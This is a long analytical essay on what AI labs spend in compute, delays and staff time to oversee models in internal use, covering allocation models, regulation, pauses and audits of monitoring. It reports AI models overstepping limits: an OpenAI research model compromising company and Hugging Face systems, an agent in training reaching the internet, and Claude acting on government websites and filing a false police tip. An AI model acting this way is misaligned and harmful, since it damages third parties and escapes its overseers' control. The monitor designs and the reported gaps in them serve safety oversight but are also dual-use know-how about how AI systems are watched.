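Buying more machines eases the shortage only slowly, because most of the company's computing comes from multi-year commitments made well before it uses the machines. Forlini puts its future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If demand grows as fast, computing stays just as scarce.

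### Customers or capability research?

Gan's economic model calculates whether capability research or customer service should give up computing power for safety research. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The regulator in the model then looks for the safest split that keeps lost service within 11.5% and delays no advance by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

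The results depend on three assumptions about returns. First, at a given level of capability, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the computing it gets, so halving its share slows research to 71% of its previous pace. Second, customers' benefit is proportional to the square root of the computing they get. Third, half of the learning in safety research needs no dedicated computing, and the other half is proportional to the square root of the computing dedicated to it.

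Suppose customers provide all the extra computing at a constant rate. To keep 88.5% of their benefit, they need 0.885² = 78% of their original computing, or 35.2% of the lab's total. Safety research gets the remaining 14.8%, which nearly triples its share but raises its output by only about 36%.

Taking the next percentage point of compute from capability research would reduce the danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives. It would also delay the end of the research by 0.11 months, or about three days, so customers would receive the research compute that much later.

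How much the delay hurts customers depends on how much computing they can use afterwards. If their share of computing rises from 35.2% to 95%, the value of their service rises by 64%, since √(0.95/0.352) = 1.64. If it returns only to 45%, the value rises by 13%. The break-even rise is 34%, which corresponds to a share of 63.5%. Customers should provide the computing if their share afterwards would be higher than that.

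Changing the assumptions can settle the matter in either direction:

| Assumption | Baseline | Capability research should contribute in any case | Customers should provide it in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's initial share of computing | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| Exponent linking the pace of research to computing | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Exponent linking customers' benefit to computing | 0.5 | at 0.25 | at 0.75 |

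Real labs fall on both sides of the 64% threshold. Gan collects estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 62% of compute spending in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. The 73% figure suggests that capability research is the cheaper source, but it includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

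Evidence on demand for AI supports the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues estimate price elasticities of about 1.1, which would imply that customers' benefit levels off very quickly as they get more computing, with an exponent near 0.1. Further cuts in computing would then hurt customers badly, so capability research should contribute to the tax regardless of what happens afterwards. However, those elasticities describe only short-run choices.

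The model's risk figures are assumed rather than estimated. The 75% chance of losing control comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tries 25%. The 63.5% threshold is the same for both, because it depends on how much danger one source of computing removes relative to the other. The threshold is more sensitive to the productivity of safety research, and drops to 38% at a tenth of the assumed productivity. In that case, the computing should come from customers even if they can use none of what research later frees, because slowing down mostly prolongs the danger.

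Gan's hypothetical lab has no aims of its own and does what the regulator decides. A real lab would also consider its revenue and its lead over competitors. One percent of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter cost $56 million. At just under $4 of sales per dollar of computing, it would have earned about $215 million from customers, or $1.3 billion over 18 months even without growth. If taking the same computing from research would really delay progress by only three days, a lab that still prefers to cut customers' service values those three days at more than $1 billion. The comparison combines one company's accounts with an invented baseline, but it gives an idea of how highly a lab must value speed to refuse to slow its research.

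### If computing became more expensive

A higher price for computing does not necessarily make labs spend less on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers who race to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat the others. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing only its own spending.

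When the developers are alike, a higher price for computing makes the outcome safer if and only if performance scales faster with computing than safety does. For example, if halving the computing halves performance but reduces safety by only 30%, expensive computing slows the race more than it weakens the safeguards. If safety depends more on computing than performance does, the same price rise makes a disaster more likely.

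Forms of internal oversight differ in how much computing they need. Researchers who read agents' work need little, so a shortage of computing hardly affects them and may leave them with less to read. Second models that review every step need at least as much computing as the agents. A government that made chips more expensive could therefore encourage human review while discouraging the automated review that labs increasingly rely on.

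Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, and that subsidising the more productive developer is often safer than subsidising a weaker one. A developer with a secure lead can be careful without being overtaken. The finding is less useful where several labs are closely matched, since giving one of them a subsidy large enough to pull ahead would be a political choice that the others would fight.

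### What outside rules ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the developers' internal use of their own models, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

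The law lets the developer decide how much oversight to use, and the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of that spending. A lab may worry more about publicity and lawsuits.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accuses Anthropic of doing this. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin says the company was the first to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right. A company that doesn't know which checks it will need next year has an honest reason to keep them out of a legal document,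 but the resulting document still requires little.

The European Union can impose much larger fines, but its rules cover less of what labs do internally. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. At the rate Anthropic was earning revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $1.4 billion a year. Developers who follow the code assess the gravest risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the main duties apply only if the developer puts the model on the European market, and a lab may use a model internally for months before it does so, if it ever does.

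In September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence addressed the problem of visibility. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with employee-like access. Such reviewers could find that a lab doesn't devote resources to oversight, but they could also let it prove that it does, which would give it some of the credit it now gets only for visible sacrifices.

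### Promises under competition

A promise to pause burdens a lab little while the danger is remote and much more once the danger arrives. If research is moving at twice the old pace, a lab that pauses for three months loses what would once have been six months of progress, while its rivals keep working. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin lists the decision among the company's failures. Amodei defends this decision, too, as a matter of flexibility.

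The decision is strong evidence that a lab won't commit on its own to the heaviest safety taxes, but weaker evidence about lighter ones. Anthropic accepted a delay of about two months before it sold a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead. A company can accept a limited sacrifice more easily than an open-ended promise whose burden will depend on its rivals' progress.

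Anthropic has acknowledged that competition affects these choices. When it published its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing, it said it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pace, but it did not say by how much.

Internal safeguards also depend on staff who are willing to object. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

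The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But a lab can impose rules on its staff, which makes internal checks easier to introduce and also lets the lab decide whom staff may talk to about those checks. If researchers believe they could be fired for raising a problem with outsiders, some will keep quiet, and the lab will miss warnings it would have wanted.

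### Slowing down together

A shared rule removes one of the largest drawbacks of oversight for a lab, which is falling behind its competitors. If oversight delays every lab's next model by a month, their order stays the same, though customers wait longer and any developer outside the agreement gains on them.

Amodei called for such coordination in September 2026. His November essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing of the most advanced AI. It also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The speed limits are the most relevant to internal use because they would apply to work that produces nothing for sale.

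On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This could reverse labs' incentive to avoid slow safety checks. A lab that has reached a limit gains little by working faster, so it loses less by running them. If the checks also supply the evidence it needs to pass the limit, running them becomes part of the fastest way to advance.

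Such a scheme depends on a good measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the limit might increase the need for oversight, because models learn to exploit their rewards during reinforcement learning.

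Dean and Larsen (2026) would regulate computing instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that labs publish how they divide their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and that auditors verify the figures. In their example, pacing reduces capability research from 66% of a lab's computing to 20%, and customers receive 51%. They suggest starting with the frameworks that SB 53 requires, so that a false figure would have legal consequences.

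A cap of this kind would reduce what a lab gives up to oversee its internal agents. Once the lab has used its allowance for capability research, extra computing can't speed up the next model, so using it for monitoring loses only the sales it might have brought in. But the lab would also have a reason to label as much work as possible as safety or monitoring. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error would be larger than the 4% share allotted in their example to research without capability benefits.

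A compute log can show how much compute a lab uses to run models that read its agents' work, but it would not include human supervision, such as the hours researchers spend reading that work.

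## What do labs actually pay?

Labs have released some figures on computing and the dates of several pauses, and outside reviewers have described parts of the labs' internal monitoring. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Labs publish almost nothing about the hours their researchers spend reading agents' work.

### Computing

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12% that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

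The 6% is a share of research compute only. Roughly 73% of Anthropic's computing budget went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, safety work took about 4.4% of the total budget, or about $34 million a week at the third quarter's rate of spending.

The filters on Anthropic's products probably need far less computing than its safety research does. If the newer classifiers, which add about 0.9% to the cost of running a model, covered all paying customers, they would use about 0.2% of the company's computing. The first version, which added 23.7% and which Anthropic found too expensive, would have used about 5%, roughly the share that safety research seems to get.

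The two amounts cover different things, though, because safety research is mostly a development tax. The 6% figure doesn't measure how much extra computing Anthropic uses to oversee each job its staff give to an agent.

The share also depends on what the company labels as safety work. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the agents being monitored, as OpenAI estimates for its own systems, then monitoring all of Anthropic's AI-driven research would take 2.4% of its research compute (20% of 12%). If the 6% includes this monitoring, 3.6% is left for safety research. If Anthropic counts the monitoring as part of ordinary operations instead, safety takes 8.4% in total. Training that makes a model both safer and more useful, as InstructGPT's did, is even harder to label.

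One week is also a short sample. If a lab starts a training run that increases its research compute by half, a 6% share falls to 4% even if the lab does the same amount of safety work. The share may have risen since that July week, because Anthropic described extending its internal monitoring in August. The share also excludes staff time and delays.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring internal work at roughly 20% of the inference compute that work uses, though it varies a lot between jobs. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

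If inference makes up 60% of the computing in a training run, a 20% overhead on inference adds 12% to the run. The same overhead would add $480 to the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 of agent work a day. A 20% overhead is double the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive for a product, and close to the overhead that Anthropic's engineers worked for a year to remove from their product. OpenAI nonetheless requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison mixes two companies and two kinds of safeguard, but it suggests that a lab will accept a larger performance tax on its research than on its products.

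### The 20% pledge

A pledged share of resources can be much harder to interpret than a measured one. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. A new team led by Leike and Sutskever was responsible for the work.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team.

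Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing might have been small. Suppose OpenAI had 1 unit of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, to 3, 9 and 27 units, for a total of 40 unit-years over the four years. A fifth of the first year's capacity, running for all four years, would have been 0.8 unit-years, or 2% of the total. A fifth of each year's capacity would have been 8 unit-years. Many people probably thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of each year's capacity, but the wording is closer to a fifth of the first year's.

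Anthropic's 6% therefore isn't necessarily less generous than OpenAI's 20%. OpenAI's pledge also shows the weakness of a target that outsiders can't check. They learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist.

Some people have compared labs by the share of their publications that concern safety, but this is a weak proxy for what labs spend on it. Labs keep most research on their leading models secret if it would help a competitor, so safety papers make up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. Product announcements lower the share. The count also depends on which sites are included, since Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site. And a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project.

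### Delay

By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had paused its staff's access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to write new tests.

A much larger disruption followed an incident that same month, in which one of OpenAI's research models compromised part of the company's research systems and some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Early evidence then suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

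On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said that its largest planned run would stay on hold until smaller ones had provided more evidence of alignment. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations, restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, and gave safety and alignment jobs priority in moving to its new, more secure systems. Many other jobs were still waiting to move when it made the announcement. For a few weeks, the safety measures slowed capability research more than alignment research, the opposite of what Leike feared.

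OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum.

The next pause began a month later. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives OpenAI's timeline. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked into the incident and added two independent layers of protection.

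Staff took about two and a half hours to make the stop in September, longer than OpenAI's own rules seemed to allow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure, which the company had introduced in August. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

During that second pause, OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had said it would resume training its most advanced models only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

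Anthropic closed higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it suspended access because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, although Anthropic called the impact minimal. Evaluations that don't need the live internet can continue. The main drawback may be less realistic testing, since a model that searches saved pages might behave differently on the real web.

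Both companies have published the dates of their pauses but not what the pauses cost. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped on those days, the company would have lost about 7% of a year. The true loss was probably much smaller, because other research continued and the lab could use some of the idle machines elsewhere. The hold on its largest run might have added to the loss, however.

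These delays are similar in length to those for customers, who waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and two months for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The two kinds overlap, because a pause in training can delay both research and sales.

### Oversight from training to release

Since the July incident, OpenAI has divided a model's life into three stages with different safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes the system. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

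| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with no internet in training | Isolation and monitoring | Safety training and review still unfinished |
| Internal use | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
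| Release | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | More safety tests, plus outside testing for the most capable models |

The research stage has the tightest restrictions. OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains its leading models without internet access and has its strongest models test the barriers continually. It monitors all inference by these models. 日本時事新聞 lists the company's reasons: the models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

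OpenAI can now stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A central system called Control Room does this in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. Stopping output this quickly would have saved little time in September, because most of the 2.5 hours probably went on deciding what to do. In that kind of incident, the job now stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

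With automatic stops, every false alarm interrupts an experiment, and if Control Room itself fails, the leading models' research output stops until the system works again. Researchers can restart an experiment, but customers would probably not tolerate a service that stopped whenever its safety system was down.

Internal use is less restricted than public use, although it could do more damage in some ways. An agent that can change source code and reach company systems could affect how OpenAI develops its next model. OpenAI calls moving a model out of isolation a major change in risk. It gives internal models the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as public ones, and still monitors everything the leading models do. Staff who use Codex, the company's coding agent, also generally have to use a tool that reviews risky actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI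 tests how a new model behaves by replaying records of earlier Codex work.

A released model goes through more testing than one that stays inside the company, and OpenAI publishes the results in a system card. It doesn't have to do the same for an internal model. But OpenAI investigates failures at any stage, even harmless ones, and any employee can propose making a failure public. If staff disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

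OpenAI's earlier rules focused more clearly on products. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before the company deployed a model with "High" dangerous capabilities, but required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. The same group advised on safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders could reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

By September 2026, OpenAI wanted a stricter standard for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any leading model continues reinforcement learning. OpenAI's goal, which it had not yet reached, was to write full safety cases. These are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use, like those made in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI enforces the rule, alignment staff will have to write and review a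 document before each run, which adds a development tax and could delay the run.

### What the monitoring covered

Anthropic's safeguards also used to differ between internal use and products. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the main protections against several catastrophic risks. To guard against customers seeking help with biological weapons, Anthropic used real-time classifiers, paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and vetted users before exempting them from the filters. To guard against sabotage by its own models, it relied on internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the models' goals.

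Much of that internal monitoring happened after the fact. Software reviewed records of staff using Claude Code, and Anthropic monitored proposed changes to its code and watched for security problems. It counted informal monitoring too, since employees might notice odd behaviour while they worked.

In the same document, Anthropic said that sabotage leading to catastrophe would become "highly plausible" if models did important technical work with very little human oversight, much as senior staff do. The risk would also depend on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, though people still supervised it.

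Anthropic expanded its internal safeguards over those six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers monitoring during training and evaluation, isolated environments, classifiers that can block an agent's actions in internal use, and a review before internal deployment. In the report, the company argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. On that view, internal use should get the stronger safeguards.

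The computing for the August monitoring may be a substantial safety tax, but people spent little time reviewing finished work. IT之家 reports that the system for reviewing this work flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that people read about 50 of them. If each took 20 minutes, the reading would take about 17 hours a week, less than half of a full-time job. A real-time system also blocked a small fraction of agents' actions before they happened.

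METR has reviewed these safeguards in several ways, with different amounts of access. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and other material from the company. Anthropic revised the report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR planned a second review to cover the changes.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also ran a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, so METR could study the agents themselves instead of relying only on what the companies wrote about them.

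The October review of Anthropic's August report was less thorough. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense, but could not test whether the monitors caught what the company expected them to.

An exercise at OpenAI shows why that difference matters. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at the company, from 21 July to 11 August, with access to its code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood when they arrived. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but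 METR has not checked the fixes or measured how much the expanded system covers.

OpenAI's own account supports the finding that its monitoring had been incomplete. Before the July incident, it mainly monitored internal coding agents, long-running sessions and the training of its leading models, and left some other training runs and some model use with tools unmonitored. It has since required monitoring whenever its leading models are used internally with tools. A three-week review by two people costs very little for a company that spends billions on computing, so lack of money can't explain why labs commission few reviews of this kind. Secrecy and the staff time needed to answer questions are more likely obstacles.

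### Filters that were off

The largest known gap in Anthropic's filters affected contractors, who were neither ordinary staff nor customers. Anthropic pays them to talk to its models and rate the answers to help train later models. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but for the next eleven months those classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms.

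The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them without strong screening. The exchanges also didn't enter Anthropic's normal review system, so it would not have caught misuse.

Once Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

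The late check therefore took little human time, since there were only 92 transcripts to read. But it could only show whether anyone had already misused the models. If someone had obtained useful help with a weapon in June 2025, finding the transcript in 2026 would have been too late to prevent that.

An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the record-keeping for the contractors' traffic. Anthropic probably didn't leave the filters off to save money, since it was already running them for customers at much greater expense and the contractors' traffic was small by comparison. The mistake suggests that the company watched its products more closely than the less visible ways of reaching the same models. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist, and it corrected February's risk rating for its models from very low to low.

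In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The company's own checks had missed this, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Slow detection also worsened an incident in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In October, Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police system had marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case with the other unintended actions from its evaluations and internal use.

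The direct harm seems to have been small, but it fell on the police, who had no part in the work and could not supervise it. The wider offline monitoring that Anthropic described in August might miss some cases like this because it covers frontier models. If a lab defines "frontier" by capability, a small model can be exempt from the monitoring and still message the wrong people.

### Before or after an incident?

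Labs have mostly adopted stronger internal safeguards after an incident. OpenAI isolated its research systems and required much more monitoring after the July incident, then added more barriers and a halt system after September's. Anthropic extended its monitoring and closed training environments after its models reached outside systems. It suspended live internet access only after finding unintended actions on real websites.

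Some safety measures did come before an incident. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools because tests suggested it had a dangerous level of hacking ability, not because it had done damage. A monitoring system also caught September's agent within minutes. OpenAI had extended that system the month before, after an earlier incident.

With products, labs more often accept the safety tax before release. Anthropic had its classifiers against biological weapons ready when it released the models that needed them, and it held Mythos Preview back from general sale because of the model's capabilities. One reason may be that a company can't take back a model's answers once millions of people can use the model. Another is that a failure in a public product attracts immediate attention.

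Waiting for an incident can be reasonable when mistakes are small and a lab notices them quickly, but it works badly when detection is slow. If agents make the same kind of mistake once a week and the lab takes two months to notice the first, eight or nine will have happened before it responds. If the lab notices within 15 minutes, it can usually respond before the second. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring therefore lets it learn from mistakes while they are still few.

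### Is internal use held to a stricter standard?

By November 2026, OpenAI had stricter standards for its research models than for its products on what the models could access and how quickly staff could stop them. It also monitored internal use more completely than customers' use. But internal models received less testing and publicity than products, even though they had access to the company's own code.

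Anthropic, for example, used its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The model was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but The Next Web notes that it had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of such models, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability.

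Skipping those tests may be sensible for an experimental model that a lab uses for a few days, but is harder to justify for one that writes a lot of the company's code. If Anthropic is right that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use, such a model should get at least as much testing as a product, though perhaps different tests. Filters against dangerous biology matter less when the users are trusted staff, while tests for sabotage and concealment matter more.

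The difference in standards between internal deployments and commercial products has narrowed since early 2026, mainly because the labs tightened internal use. It is less clear whether their staff will keep up the new checks once the pressure eases. A research team that stops reading alerts may get no negative feedback until the next incident, whereas a product team that weakens a filter risks customer complaints or a worse ranking by outside testers.

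### How much can the labs' own figures settle?

Anthropic published its 6% figure to give the public a better view of what happens inside a lab. Wheatley quotes the company as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of how long a chip ran and which model it ran, but someone still has to decide whether the work counted as safety. Dean and Larsen propose a system that would log monitoring as a separate type of work, alongside research and internal inference. This would remove one ambiguity in the 6%, and weekly figures would remove another.

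Anthropic's risk reports contain a good deal that the company might have preferred to keep quiet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) took the August one as moderately good news overall, assuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders have to make some assumption of this kind. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section left out or misrepresented what the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model judged the section largely faithful, but criticised the company for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident.

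As Mythos 5 noted in the review, a model isn't an independent auditor of the developer that trained it. Outsiders with similar access would be better placed to check the labs' figures. OpenAI began admitting such outsiders in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the first four organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under agreed rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Anthropic plans something similar.

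Assessors could check most of what the labs now leave out, such as how many flagged transcripts people read and how long jobs waited after a pause. The loss to research would be harder to measure. Nobody knows which results a lab would have had without the delay, so even a lab that wanted to publish the full loss from its August pause would have to estimate it.
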